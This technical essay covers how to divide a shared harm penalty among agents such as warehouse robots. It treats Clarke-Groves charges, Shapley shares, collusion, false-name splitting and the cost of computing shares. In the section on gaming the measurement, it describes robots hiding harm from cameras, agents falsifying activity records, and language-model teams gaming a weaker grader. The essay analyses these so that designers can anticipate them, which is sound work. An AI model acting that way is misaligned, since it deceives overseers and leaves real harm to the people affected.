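Suppose the admitted robots split the harm equally. The third firm's trip is worth 4, but the firm can claim it is worth 7. Reported welfare is then highest with all three robots, so robot 3 gets in, and its firm pays 9/3 = 3 and gains 1. Actual welfare falls from 10 to 9.

The Clarke-Groves charge, named after the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, removes the gain from this lie. Each agent pays the amount by which its presence lowers the welfare of everyone else. Let S be the group that the designer admits, r_j the value that firm j reports, and V_−i the highest reported welfare that is possible without agent i. An admitted agent pays

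x_i = V_−i − [Σ_j≠i r_j − H(S)],

where the sum covers the other members of S. Without robot 1, the operator would admit robots 2 and 3, for a welfare of 10 − 4 = 6. With robot 1 present, the others' benefit minus the harm is 6 − 4 = 2, so robot 1 pays 4. Robot 2 also pays 4. The difference rule would charge each of them 3, the harm it adds. They pay 1 more here because each also keeps out robot 3, which would have added 4 in benefit and 3 in harm.

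To see why truth is the best report, subtract the charge from the agent's true value v_i:

v_i − x_i = [v_i + Σ_j≠i r_j − H(S)] − V_−i.

V_−i doesn't use agent i's report, so the agent can't influence it. The bracket is welfare calculated from agent i's true value and the others' reports. Since the designer chooses S to maximise reported welfare, reporting v_i leads the designer to choose the S that maximises agent i's payoff. If the third firm claims 7 for a trip worth 4, it pays 10 − (14 − 9) = 5 and loses 1.

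The two charges add up to 8, twice the harm. As under the difference rule, the total always covers a convex harm but can fall far short of a concave one. Dobzinski and Ovadia (2018), in *Combinatorial Cost Sharing*, give the example of a service that costs the same however many people use it. The corridor is similar if the first robot blocks it completely, causing a harm of 100, and further robots add no harm. If two firms each value a trip at more than 100, the operator admits both robots and neither firm pays anything, since the other's robot would have blocked the corridor anyway.

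### Choosing between balance and efficiency

A better charging rule can't solve this problem. Dobzinski and Ovadia give a short proof, applied here to the blocked corridor. Suppose two firms each value a trip at 100. Welfare is 200 − 100 = 100 if both robots enter and zero otherwise, so a rule that guarantees any fixed fraction of the best welfare must admit both. If the charges cover the harm, at least one robot, say robot 1, pays a positive amount p.

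Now suppose robot 1's trip is worth only p/2. The rule can't admit it for p/2 or less, because a firm with a trip worth 100 would then claim p/2 to get the lower price. So robot 1 stays out, and welfare is zero whether or not robot 2 gets in, while admitting both would give p/2. A truthful rule that always covers the harm therefore can't guarantee any positive fraction of the best welfare.

Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, compared these two approaches. They required that no agent receives money, that no truthful agent loses by taking part, and that any agent can secure a place by reporting a high enough value. The Clarke-Groves charge given above is the only efficient and truthful rule that meets these conditions, apart from differences in how ties are handled. A harm or cost is submodular if the amount an agent adds to it never rises as more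 agents join, as with a concave harm. When the harm is submodular, the charges either equal the total harm or fall short of it.

A designer who insists on balance has more choice, because many rules are available. All of them use cross-monotonic shares, which means that no agent's share rises when others join. The Shapley share has this property when harm is submodular. The designer calculates shares for all the agents and removes any agent that reported less than its share. The remaining agents then face higher shares, so the designer repeats the check until every agent left has reported at least its share.

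This procedure can turn away agents that should have worked. Suppose three robots share a penalty of 100 for using the blocked corridor, and their trips are worth 90, 45 and 30. Each share is 33.3, so the third robot drops out. The shares of the other two rise to 50, so the second drops out. The first would then bear the full 100, so it drops out too. No robot works, although all three together would have produced a welfare of 65.

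Moulin and Shenker proved that Shapley shares have the smallest worst-case welfare loss of all rules based on cross-monotonic shares. Their formulas give the following figures for the blocked corridor.

| Robots | Largest welfare loss with Shapley shares | Largest deficit with Clarke-Groves charges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 83.3 | 100 |
| 4 | 108.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 192.9 | 100 |

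A welfare loss means that useful work doesn't happen, while a deficit means that a treasury or the victims must bear part of the harm. Moulin and Shenker preferred the balanced rules, mainly because groups of agents can easily manipulate the Clarke-Groves charge.

### Groups that lie together

In one example, a service costs 3 for one user, 5 for two and 6 for three. It is worth 4 to the first user and 1.2 to each of the others. With truthful reports, only the first user gets the service, at a price of 3. If the other two both claim a value of 4, all three get it and each pays 1, the cost of adding the last user. Both liars gain 0.2 and the first user saves 2, while whoever covers the deficit loses 3. The liars have to trust each other, because if only one of them lies, that user pays 1.8 for a service worth 1.2.

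Other manipulations carry no such risk. Suppose serving either of two users costs 6, serving both costs 8, and each values the service at 5. Each pays 3. If the first user claims to value the service at 7, its own charge stays at 3 but the second user's falls to 2. If both claim 7, each pays 2, and the deficit doubles from 2 to 4.

A rule is group-strategyproof if no group of agents can misreport so that at least one member gains and none loses. Moulin and Shenker proved that every rule based on cross-monotonic shares has this property. They also stated that, when costs are submodular, any balanced, group-strategyproof rule that meets their other conditions gives the agents the same payoffs as a rule based on cross-monotonic shares.

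A group can lower its members' shares only by keeping in some agents that the designer would have removed if everyone had reported honestly. The agent that the designer would have removed first loses by staying, because its share was already higher than its value when at least as many others were present.

Pountourakis and Vidali (2018), in *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing*, found the exact condition for group-strategyproofness, which they call Fence Monotonicity. It applies to any cost function, whether or not the rule balances. The first part requires that, for any choice of agents the rule must admit and agents it must exclude, there is at least one permitted group in which every member pays the least it could pay in any permitted group. Two further parts deal with adding agents. Fence Monotonicity allows more rules than cross-monotonicity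 does, but Pountourakis and Vidali don't know of a fast way to run them all. They also mention a weaker standard, which counts a manipulation only if every member of the group strictly gains. The one-sided favour in the last example would be allowed under that standard, because the user who does it gains nothing.

### Why convex harms need different rules

Convex harms rule out the usual cross-monotonic shares, because each newcomer makes the others' activity more harmful. With a harm of N², a robot's Shapley share is 1 when it is alone, 2 with one other robot and 3 with two others. Suppose three firms each have a robot whose trip is worth 2.5, and the designer uses the removal procedure. If the firms report truthfully, each robot faces a share of 3 and all three drop out. If one firm instead reports a value of 3.5, its robot stays while the others leave, so the firm pays only 1 and gains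 1.5. If all three firms report 3.5, all three robots stay and each firm loses 0.5.

For yes-or-no activities with convex harm, Moulin and Shenker report that the balanced rules that resist collusion by groups are essentially those that approach agents in a fixed order. The first robot in the order can take part for a penalty of 1. If it accepts, the next can take part for a penalty of 3, and if both accept, the third can take part for a penalty of 5. An agent's report can't change the penalty it is offered. But identical robots receive different penalties, and the designer can only soften this unfairness by drawing the order at random before asking for reports.

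A fixed order can also let in the wrong robot. Suppose the first robot's trip is worth 1.5 and the second's is worth 2.9. The first robot enters and takes a penalty of 1, the second stays out because its penalty would be 3, and welfare is 0.5. Letting in only the second robot would have given a welfare of 1.9.

The second firm could pay the first 0.6 to stay out. Its robot would then enter for 1, and both firms would be better off. Group-strategyproofness does not rule this out, because the definition assumes that members can't pay each other. The bribe raises welfare in this example, but in general a group-strategyproof rule may not prevent collusion between firms that can exchange money.

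Designers have more options when agents choose how many units of activity to carry out. According to Kamble and Walrand, rules that add up marginal harms as activity grows from zero, such as the serial rule, can resist collusion when harm is convex. If the designer asks agents to report their benefits, computes the equilibrium under the serial rule and assigns the resulting activity levels, no agent will gain by lying.

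### Registering as several agents

Suppose a harm of 100 occurs when total activity reaches 2, and agents A, B and C have activities of 2, 1 and 1. If the agents join one by one, A causes the harm when it comes first or second, which happens in four of the six possible orders. Its Shapley share is therefore 66.7, and B and C pay 16.7 each. If A registers as two agents with an activity of 1 each, all four agents are identical and pay 25 each. A now pays 50 in total, although its activity hasn't changed, and B and C together pay the 16.7 that A saves.

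| Rule | A pays as one agent | A pays as two agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley | 66.7 | 50 |
| Proportional | 50 | 50 |
| Equal split | 33.3 | 50 |
| Serial | 33.3 | 50 |

Splitting raises A's penalty under the serial rule in this example, but it can lower an agent's penalty when harm is convex. With activities of 1, 2 and 3, and harm equal to the square of total activity, the largest agent's penalty is 22 under the serial rule. If that agent registers as three agents with an activity of 1 each, each receives a penalty of 5, so its total falls to 15. The other two agents' penalties rise from 3 and 11 to 5 and 16. The serial rule therefore protects small agents from large ones only if a large agent can't register as several small ones.

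An agent can avoid its entire penalty under the difference rule by splitting into two identities. If a harm of 100 occurs once total activity reaches 1, an agent alone in the corridor with an activity of 2 receives a penalty of 100. If it registers as two agents with an activity of 1 each, neither receives a penalty, because either would have caused the harm without the other.

#### How much a split can change the Shapley share

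*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studied games like this threshold harm, in which a result occurs once total weight reaches some level. Three agents, each with a weight of 2, have equal shares, and one of them splits into two agents with a weight of 1 each. For a harm of 100, its penalty changes as follows:

| Weight at which harm occurs | Before the split | After the split |
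| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 33.3 | 50 |

With n agents, an agent that splits into two identities can multiply its share by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2. Splitting can also shrink the share to as little as 2/(n + 1) of the original, which is 2 per cent with 99 agents. An agent facing a penalty wants a smaller share, so the larger of these two effects is the one that can help it.

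Aziz and colleagues also proved that finding out whether an agent can raise its share by splitting is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection here, because an agent facing a penalty wants to lower its share, and because the calculation is easy when weights are small whole numbers.

Under the Shapley share, players can gain either by splitting into several identities or by merging into one. In examples from *Mechanism Design in Max-Flows* (2025), which divides the value of a flow through a network, one player raises its total payment from 1/30 to 2/42 by splitting, and two others raise their combined payment from 2/6 to 1/2 by merging.

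#### Rules that make splitting pointless

Ju and Miyagawa (2003) proved in *Coalitional Manipulations and Generalized Proportional Rules* that, with at least three agents, the proportional rule is the only balanced rule with non-negative shares under which no agents gain by merging or splitting. They assume that the amount to divide depends on total activity but not on who carries it out.

A short version of the argument assumes that names don't matter. Keep total activity S fixed, so the harm H is fixed too. If all the agents except one merge, together they must pay the same as before, so the remaining agent's share can't change either. Its share therefore depends only on its own activity a, and we can write it as φ(a). Merging two agents mustn't change what they pay together, so

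φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

If no share is negative, φ must be proportional to activity, which gives φ(a) = aH/S.

When activities differ in how much harm they cause, dividing the penalty in proportion to activity doesn't make sense. For activities that come in whole units, *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* (2004) shows that the Aumann-Shapley rule is the only one that satisfies additivity and the dummy axiom and never makes it profitable to merge or split. This is consistent with the result for the proportional rule, since the two rules agree when harm depends only on total activity. A designer who wants this protection must give up the serial rule's better worst-case welfare in large groups.

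*Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025) considers players who can divide their stake among several pools under different names, as on a blockchain. Equilibria under Shapley sharing withstand this manipulation, but proportional sharing is vulnerable to it. Proportional sharing is immune to splitting when all the identities share one total, but a player who can choose among several pools can also change the totals.

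#### Splitting jobs in a queue

The robots could also take turns in the corridor, and then the harm is the time they spend waiting. Suppose robot A needs the corridor for two minutes and robot B for one. If the shortest job goes first, A finishes after three minutes. If A splits its job into four half-minute pieces, they all go before B's job, and A finishes after two minutes. If the longest job goes first instead, robots gain by merging their jobs.

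Moulin (2008), in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, showed that every rule without randomness can be exploited by splitting or merging jobs. He proposes choosing the last job at random, with probabilities proportional to size, and repeating the draw for the remaining jobs. In our example, A goes last with probability 2/3, so it finishes after 2.67 minutes on average. If A splits its job into two one-minute pieces, one of them is last with probability 2/3, so its average finishing time is the same. The rule works only for users who care about average waiting time.

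*On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* proves that, under the shortest-first rule, no cash payments between users can prevent both splitting and merging of jobs when the server can observe each job's length but not its owner.

#### Finding out who owns what

The designer can instead keep the Shapley share and try to work out which identities belong together. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, did this for a market that pays suppliers of training data. They first proved that no rule that pays registered identities their exact Shapley shares can make false names unprofitable in every case. For example, if two suppliers' data is worth 1 together and nothing apart, each receives 1/2. If one of them splits its data between two names and all three parts are necessary, it receives 2/3 in total.

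One remedy groups items that appear to be copies or to come from the same source, and calculates shares for the groups. In simulations with eight suppliers, one supplier duplicated data and spread it over false names, which raised its payment by 74% under ordinary Shapley shares. With grouping, the supplier was paid about 4% less than if it had been honest.

But the method did not help when the supplier divided its data among three names without copying anything. The gain was about 60% with or without grouping, and only knowledge of the true owners removed it. Grouping items too readily raised the gain to 84%, because the method merged data from unrelated suppliers. *Anonymity-proof Shapley value* instead adapts the Shapley value itself to open environments like the internet.

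A warehouse operator can avoid most of this difficulty by billing firms instead of robots and asking for proof of ownership. A registration fee also helps. Agent A saved 16.7 by registering twice, so a fee of 20 per agent would have made the second registration unprofitable. But honest firms with many small robots would also have to pay the fee. Split identities are harder to prevent among software agents than among robots, because creating another account costs almost nothing.

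### Collusion under full charge

Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree to maximise their combined payoff. Under full charge each of them pays the whole harm, so together they receive

b_1(a_1) + b_2(a_2) − 2H(a).

Agent 1 now stops where

b_1′(a_1) = 2 × ∂H/∂a_1.

If k agents collude, they jointly face k times the marginal harm and cut their activity too far. This is why polluters who could communicate cut their emissions below the social optimum in the experiments on ambient taxes.

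The same thing happens to a lesser extent under the difference rule with absence as the baseline. Agent 1's activity also raises the harm that agent 2 adds, and the pair counts this increase twice, once in each agent's penalty. With the squared harm, the pair's marginal penalty for agent 1's activity is 2S + 2a_2, compared with 4S under full charge. The table shows the resulting equilibria in the running example.

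| Who colludes | Activities, full charge | Welfare | Activities, difference rule | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 27 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 27 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 3 | 18 | 1, 1, 2 | 26 |
| All three | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 17.3 | 1, 1, 1 | 24 |

(Under the difference rule, colluding agents don't care how they divide the work among themselves. The table assumes that they divide it equally.)

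Under full charge, collusion between only two agents may not last. Without an agreement, agents 1 and 2 have a combined payoff of −9. If they cut their activity to 0.6 each while agent 3 stays at 1.5, their combined payoff rises to −0.9. But agent 3 then increases its activity, and the pair's combined payoff falls to −18 at the new equilibrium. An agreement among all three agents avoids this problem and raises their combined payoff from −13.5 to 10.8.

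Robots with a single owner will collude by default if the owner trains them to reduce their total penalty. The designer should treat them as one agent and apply the difference rule to the whole fleet, so that the owner is charged for the fleet's marginal harm exactly once. Firms that collude secretly are harder to deal with, because the designer doesn't know which agents to group.

### Gaming the measurement

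An agent can also make the harm look smaller than it is, and a rule that gives it the full incentive to reduce harm also gives it the full incentive to hide harm. For example, a robot might push waiting people out of the camera's view. Suppose this lowers the robot's reward by 2 and the measured harm by 5. Under full charge or the difference rule, its penalty falls by 5, so it gains 3 overall. Under an equal split among three robots, its penalty falls by only 1.67, so it has no reason to do it.

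Experimental results may not match this calculation, however. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a small student study at Stanford, Park found that teams of language models gamed a weaker model's grading less under counterfactual credit than when the grader scored each agent separately.

When a rule uses activity records, agents can also falsify those records. Suppose three agents have activities of 1, 2 and 3, with a total harm of 36, and the second agent hides half of its activity. Under the proportional rule, its penalty falls from 12 to 36/5 = 7.2, and the other two agents' penalties rise by a combined 4.8. Full charge doesn't have this weakness because it uses only the total harm.

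The operator can use random inspections to deter agents from hiding activity. An agent that saves 4.8 by hiding activity will stop if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds 4.8. If the operator inspects one agent in ten, the fine must exceed 48, which is more than the entire harm. A firm with few assets may be unable to pay that much, so the operator would have to inspect it more often or require a deposit.

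## Computing the shares for many agents

A warehouse operator with 100 robots may want new shares after every shift or, in training, after every simulated second. The computing time depends mainly on how many times the operator has to evaluate the harm function, because each evaluation may require a simulation. Full charge, an equal split and the proportional rule use only the harm that occurred. The difference rule with a fixed baseline needs one extra evaluation per agent.

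| Rule | Evaluations | 20 agents | 100 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full charge, equal split, proportional | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Serial | n | 20 | 100 |
| Difference rule, fixed baseline | n + 1 | 21 | 101 |
| Aumann-Shapley, approximated in 10 steps | 10(n + 1) | 210 | 1,010 |
| Shapley, exact | 2^n | 1,048,576 | about 10^30 |

An agent's Shapley share depends on the harm of every group with and without that agent, so the operator has to evaluate the harm of all 2^n groups of n agents. If each evaluation takes one second, computing the shares for 20 agents takes 21 seconds under the difference rule and 12 days under the Shapley rule. For 30 agents, the Shapley rule takes 34 years. The Clarke-Groves charge can take just as long to compute, because the operator first has to find the group with the highest reported welfare, which may mean checking every group.

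### Why exact Shapley shares are hard to compute

Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, argue that a notion of fairness is unfair if applying it takes a supercomputer. When the designer can learn about the harm function only by evaluating it, computing exact Shapley shares requires evaluating it for every group of agents. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues, in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games*, point out that changing the value of any single group changes every agent's share. A method that skips a group gives the same answer whether that group's harm is 10 or 1,000, so it must be wrong in at least one case. This argument doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

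Even when a designer has a formula for the harm, the shares may be hard to calculate. Suppose the robots have different weights, and a group causes harm if it has more than half of the total weight. Liben-Nowell and colleagues cite proofs that it is NP-hard to tell whether a given robot's share in such a game is above zero, and #P-hard to calculate the share exactly. (#P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions.) If P and NP differ, which nobody has proved, then no method is fast in every case.

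The difficulty disappears when the weights are small whole numbers, because one can then calculate the share from a table of how many groups have each size and total weight. For 100 robots and a threshold of 1,000, the table has about 100,000 entries.

### Estimating shares from random orders

A designer who can accept a small error can draw some joining orders at random instead of going through all of them. For each order, the designer adds the agents one by one and records how much harm each adds. An agent's estimated share is the average harm it adds across the sampled orders. With n agents, each order takes n evaluations. The amounts recorded for each order sum to the total harm, so the estimated shares do too, however few orders the designer draws.

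Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of orders. If ε is the permitted error, as a fraction of the range of an agent's contributions, and δ is the permitted chance of a larger error, then

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

orders are enough for one agent. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, this is 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,400 orders. To cover all n agents at once, 2n replaces the 2 in the logarithm. With 20 agents, that gives about 33,400 orders and 668,000 evaluations, which is not much better than the 1.05 million for an exact answer. With 100 agents, it gives about 4.1 million evaluations instead of 10^30. Allowing an error of 5% would reduce these numbers by a factor of 25.

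These errors are fractions of the range, however, and an agent's share often becomes a smaller part of that range as the group grows. Suppose a harm of 100 begins once half of the 100 robots are in the corridor. In each order, one robot adds 100 and the others add nothing, so each robot's share is 1. An error of 1% of the range is as large as the share itself. Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.84 million as the number of orders needed to reduce the error to a tenth of the share, and this number grows in proportion to n². The inequality overestimates the number here because it doesn't account for how rarely a given robot adds anything. A calculation from the actual variance gives about 38,000 orders, which grows in proportion to n.

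For convex harms that never fall when an agent joins, Liben-Nowell and colleagues give a guarantee relative to the shares themselves. With

m = 4n(n − 1)/ε²

orders, every estimate is within a fraction ε of the true share with a probability of at least 3/4. An agent adds most when it joins last, which happens in one order out of n, so its contribution is never more than n times its share. This limits the variance. For 100 agents and an error of 10%, the formula gives almost 4 million orders. (Liben-Nowell and colleagues later found a mistake in their proof and refer readers to a corrected one in Sasan Maleki's 2015 thesis.) They also prove that no such guarantee is possible if either condition on the harm is missing.

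*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) studies payments to a growing number of data suppliers. In that setting, an estimation error that shrinks faster than log(n)/n is enough, where n is the number of suppliers. This bound falls from about 0.046 with 100 suppliers to 0.007 with 1,000.

### What sampling error does to incentives

Random errors that average out to zero don't change the incentive of an agent that cares only about its average penalty. The designer could even draw a single random order of the agents and penalize each one for the harm it adds in that order. In a corridor where any two of three robots cause a harm of 100, the second robot in the order would get a penalty of 100 and the other two would get none. This would be a harsh way to set fines, but it could work in training if the designer drew a new order at every step. It takes about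 as many evaluations per step as the difference rule, though the signal is noisier.

The noise matters more when an agent compares two actions. If one agent in the running example raises its activity from 1.5 to 1.6 while the other two stay at 1.5, its Shapley share rises from 6.75 to 7.36. If the designer estimates each share from 150 separate random orders, the estimates have standard deviations of about 0.30 and 0.32. The higher activity will then appear to have the lower penalty about 8% of the time.

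Using the same orders for both estimates removes this problem. The agent's contribution then rises by 0.31 if it joins first, 0.61 if it joins second and 0.91 if it joins last, so one order is enough to show that more activity brings a larger penalty. Replaying a simulated fire with the same random events works on the same principle.

The designer should also draw the orders after the agents have acted. When harm is convex, an agent that knew it came early in most of the sampled orders would expect a low penalty and work too much.

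### Estimators from 2026

Sampling orders uses each evaluation for only two agents, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. Newer methods use the harm of each sampled group for every agent, by raising the estimates for members of the group and lowering those for everyone else, with weights that depend on the group's size. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, prove that a number of evaluations proportional to

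(n/ε²) × log(1/δ)

is then enough to keep the combined error of all the shares below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that the harm stays within a fixed limit. The combined error is the square root of the sum of squared errors. For a fixed typical error per agent, the number of evaluations therefore doesn't grow with n at all. But if the error has to shrink in proportion to 1/n, as the shares often do, the number again grows with n².

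Li and colleagues' algorithm also subtracts the average harm of the sampled groups, which reduces noise for the same reason that a baseline helps a learning agent. They tested it on problems with 32 to 3,072 players. It did well across a broad family of rules related to the Shapley share, but an existing method was sometimes much better for the Shapley share itself.

Many estimators evaluate each sampled group together with its complement, the group of all the other agents. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains that this helps because the Shapley shares depend only on the differences between each group's harm and its complement's. Any part of the harm function that is the same for both has no effect on the shares. The paper's method, OddSHAP, looks for important interactions among the agents, fits a formula that includes only the part of the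 function that affects the shares, and calculates the shares from that formula.

They compared estimators on machine-learning models, where the players are the model's inputs and the total to divide is its prediction. Each estimator had about 100 evaluations per player. The table gives each estimator's mean squared error as a percentage of the error from sampling orders.

| Method | 14 players | 30 players | 60 players | 101 players |
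| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled orders | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LeverageSHAP | 12% | 29% | 20% | 28% |
| RegressionMSR | 5% | 273% | 7% | 21% |
| OddSHAP | 7% | 4% | 1% | 5% |

The column for 60 players shows one of two such tests. With 101 players, sampling orders would need about 20 times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP. OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tests, although RegressionMSR did better in two of the smallest. Model predictions may be smoother than physical harms, so a designer should check these methods against exact shares in a small group before relying on them.

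### Harms with a simple structure

Splitting the harm into separate parts can reduce computation far more than a better estimator can. If 100 robots work in ten separate corridors, ten to a corridor, the total harm is the sum of ten local harms. Because Shapley shares are additive, the designer can divide each local harm separately and compute exact shares with 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 evaluations. Under the difference rule, the designer only has to recalculate the harm in the removed robot's corridor.

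If the harm depends only on how many agents are present, they all have the same Shapley share, and one evaluation is enough. With two types of robot, 50 of each, the harm depends on two counts from 0 to 50, so there are only 51 × 51 = 2,601 cases to evaluate.

The harm may also be a sum over pairs of agents, such as collisions between robots. Each member of a pair then bears half of the pair's harm, as with the squared harm in the running example. Deng and Papadimitriou prove this for any sum over pairs. For 100 robots, the designer needs 5,050 evaluations, one for each robot and each pair. The method extends to harms that arise among three or more agents at a time, but the number of groups grows quickly, since 100 robots already form 161,700 groups of three.

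A pairwise model can be badly wrong for a threshold harm. If any two robots are enough to block the corridor and cause a harm of 100, the model adds up the three pairs among three robots and predicts a harm of 300, when the true harm is still 100.

#### Coordination graphs

A coordination graph shows which agents affect each other. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses one to train agents that must spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. The method treats every pair of agents as a separate small problem and uses a single neural network for all the pairs, so the number of networks doesn't grow with the team. The network predicts task reward and collisions separately, so a designer can change the weight on collisions without retraining.

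The agents choose their actions by passing messages about how good each action would be for each pair of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions but only 45 pairs. In tests with teams of three to ten agents, the method generally covered at least as many landmarks as five other methods at the same level of safety, though with ten agents one of those methods had similar coverage at some settings. The larger teams had smaller agents, which made collisions easier to avoid.

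The guarantees assume that rewards and harms are sums over pairs of agents, and that an agent's next position depends only on its own position and action. Robots that physically block each other violate the second assumption. Some error remains even when both assumptions hold, because an agent can belong to several pairs and the best action for one pair may be bad for another. This error disappears if no agent belongs to more than one pair, and it is small when agents affect each other only weakly.

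### Working out what would have happened

Counting evaluations is useful only if someone can work out the harm that a group would have caused, even if that group never worked together. To estimate how much waiting there would have been without robot 7, a simulator needs a model of how people and robots move through the corridor and how a delay in one place causes another. The operator also has to decide what happens to robot 7's shelves, because the corridor would be emptier if nobody carried them but might be just as crowded as before if the other robots made extra trips.

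Each evaluation can therefore require solving an optimisation problem. *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) shows that sampling can estimate Shapley shares to within a small percentage in a reasonable number of steps, but assumes that one can quickly find the best allocation for any group of agents. This assumption may fail if the robots choose their routes by solving a hard scheduling problem.

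Shapley shares also need a model that works far from normal conditions. In a random order, an agent is equally likely to join first, last, or at any position in between. If the operator has checked a simulator only against days with 18 to 20 robots, the simulator must still predict the harm from three. The difference rule with absence as the baseline needs only the harm with one robot missing, which is much closer to what the operator has seen. This is a strong practical reason to prefer the difference rule when the model of harm comes from data.

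Even that can require more information than the agents have. In the landmark task, the learning signal compares how well the team covers the landmarks with and without each agent, so the training program needs every agent's position. After training, the agents can act on local information.

### Learning from the groups that occurred

Sometimes the only evidence is a record of which agents were active and how much harm resulted. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii, 2017) gives the example of a phone whose apps share a battery. The phone can record how much power different combinations of apps use, but nobody can look up the power use of a combination that never ran.

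If the agents' harms simply add up and the agents are active independently of each other, the designer can estimate each agent's share by comparing average harm when that agent is present with average harm when it is absent. Without independence, the comparison can go wrong. For example, a robot that works only on busy days will appear to cause delays that the crowd causes.

In general, such records may not be enough, however many there are. Suppose there are two fleets of 50 robots. If any robots from one fleet work, they scratch the floor, which costs 1 to repair. If any from the other fleet work, they leak oil, which costs 100 to clean up. Neither cost depends on how many robots work. If each robot works on a given day with a probability of one half, the chance that a particular fleet is absent is less than one in 10^15. The records will show a harm of 101 every day, and you can't tell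 from them which fleet leaks. Yet each robot's Shapley share is 0.02 in the fleet that scratches the floor and 2 in the fleet that leaks. Balkanski and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that one can't estimate Shapley shares from random groups to within any fixed factor, even for harms that one can learn to predict.

If harms are concave and an agent that joins last still adds at least a fraction 1 − κ of the harm it would cause alone, one can estimate its share to within a factor of about √(1 − κ) from enough randomly formed groups, and no method can do better. For example, if the fraction is 64%, the estimate is between 80% and 125% of the true share.

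A designer who can run experiments should randomly choose how many agents are active, with every number equally likely, and then which ones. Shapley shares are easy to estimate from the results because small and large groups both appear often. If each of 100 robots is instead active with probability one half, nearly all the groups have about 50 members.

Balkanski and colleagues also propose a different share that can always be learned from observed groups. It splits the harm of each group equally among the agents present and averages the results. The shares add up to the average harm, and an agent that is never present has a share of zero. But a harmless robot that always works next to a leaking one gets the same share as the leaking one, so the incentives are as weak as under any other equal split among the active agents.

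The data can be more useful if the aim is only to prevent complaints. Suppose a group complains when its members' shares add up to more than the harm they would cause by themselves. Balkanski and colleagues find balanced shares under which none of the observed groups would complain. If there are shares under which no group would complain, a number of observations proportional to n/δ² is enough to ensure that a new group from the same source complains with probability at most δ. For convex harms, there are generally no shares that would prevent every group from complaining.

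### Sending information between agents

When the relevant information is spread over a network, sending it can take more resources than the calculation. In *Sharing the Cost of Multicast Transmissions*, Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and Shenker study a film sent from one source to many users along a tree of links. Each link has a cost, and the users report how much they value the film. The paper compares Shapley shares with the Clarke-Groves charge, there called "marginal cost".

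The marginal-cost rule needs exactly two messages per link. First, each point in the network sends the next point towards the source the welfare its branch adds, which is the users' total value minus the cost of the links. A branch with negative welfare doesn't get the film. Then a message travels back with the smallest welfare along the path from the source. Each user pays its value minus this number, or nothing if its value is lower.

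Suppose a single link that costs 3 leads to two users who value the film at 4 and 2. Sending it to both gives a welfare of 6 − 3 = 3. Without the first user, the film would not be worth sending, because the second user's value of 2 is less than the cost of the link. The first user pays 1 and the second pays nothing. These payments cover 1 of the 3 that the link costs, whereas Shapley shares of 1.5 each would cover all of it.

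Under the Shapley rule, the users beyond a link split its cost equally. If the set of users is fixed, calculating the prices also takes two passes, one to count the users and one to add up their shares. But if users can drop out when the price is too high, the network may have to repeat the calculation once for each user. With 1,000 links and 1,000 users, the marginal-cost rule takes 2,000 messages, while the Shapley rule can take about a million. Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that any method whose messages are weighted sums of the numbers available to the sender has this quadratic growth in the worst case. If all the users can send their information to one computer, both rules are easy to calculate.

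The marginal-cost rule loses its advantage if the network also has to choose the best tree of links, because even approximating the maximum welfare to within a constant factor is then NP-hard. A designer who divides a penalty after the agents have acted avoids both difficulties, because nobody can drop out and the group is already fixed. For harms that arise along such a tree, computing the Shapley shares then takes only two messages per link.

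## Training agents on a divided penalty

Three studies have trained agents on a divided penalty for a shared harm. One sets each agent's share according to how much harm it could have avoided, another according to how strongly its actions affect the harm, and the third chooses the shares that leave the group best off. Related work on teams of language models mostly divides the reward for a correct answer. In all of these experiments one designer trains every agent, so they provide no evidence about false reports, split identities or collusion. We can only infer from the formulas how a self-interested owner might exploit them.

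### Blame for avoidable harm

In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method, RECON, each robot first plans its own task as if it were alone. A central monitor with a model of the harm calculates the joint penalty that these plans would produce. RECON divides this penalty among the robots, and each robot plans again, using its share to choose among plans that are good enough for its task.

A robot's share depends on H_i,min, the lowest harm it could have brought about while the other robots stayed as they were. To find this number, RECON varies only the things that affect the harm and that the robot controls, such as the size of its shelf. The robot's score is

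b_i = ½ × [H_max + ε + (H − H_i,min)],

where H is the actual harm, H_max is the largest harm possible in any situation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The share is then

x_i = H × b_i / (b_1 + … + b_n),

which makes the rule balanced.

Suppose three robots with large shelves and one harmless robot are in the corridor. With N large shelves the harm is 10·ln(1 + N), and there are never more than three, so H and H_max are both 13.86. Each robot with a large shelf could have lowered the harm to 10.99, so its score is ½ × (13.86 + 2.88) = 8.37. The harmless robot could not have lowered the harm, but its score is still ½ × 13.86 = 6.93. Each robot with a large shelf therefore bears 26.1% of the penalty, or 3.62, and the harmless robot bears 21.6%, or 3.00, although its Shapley share would be zero.

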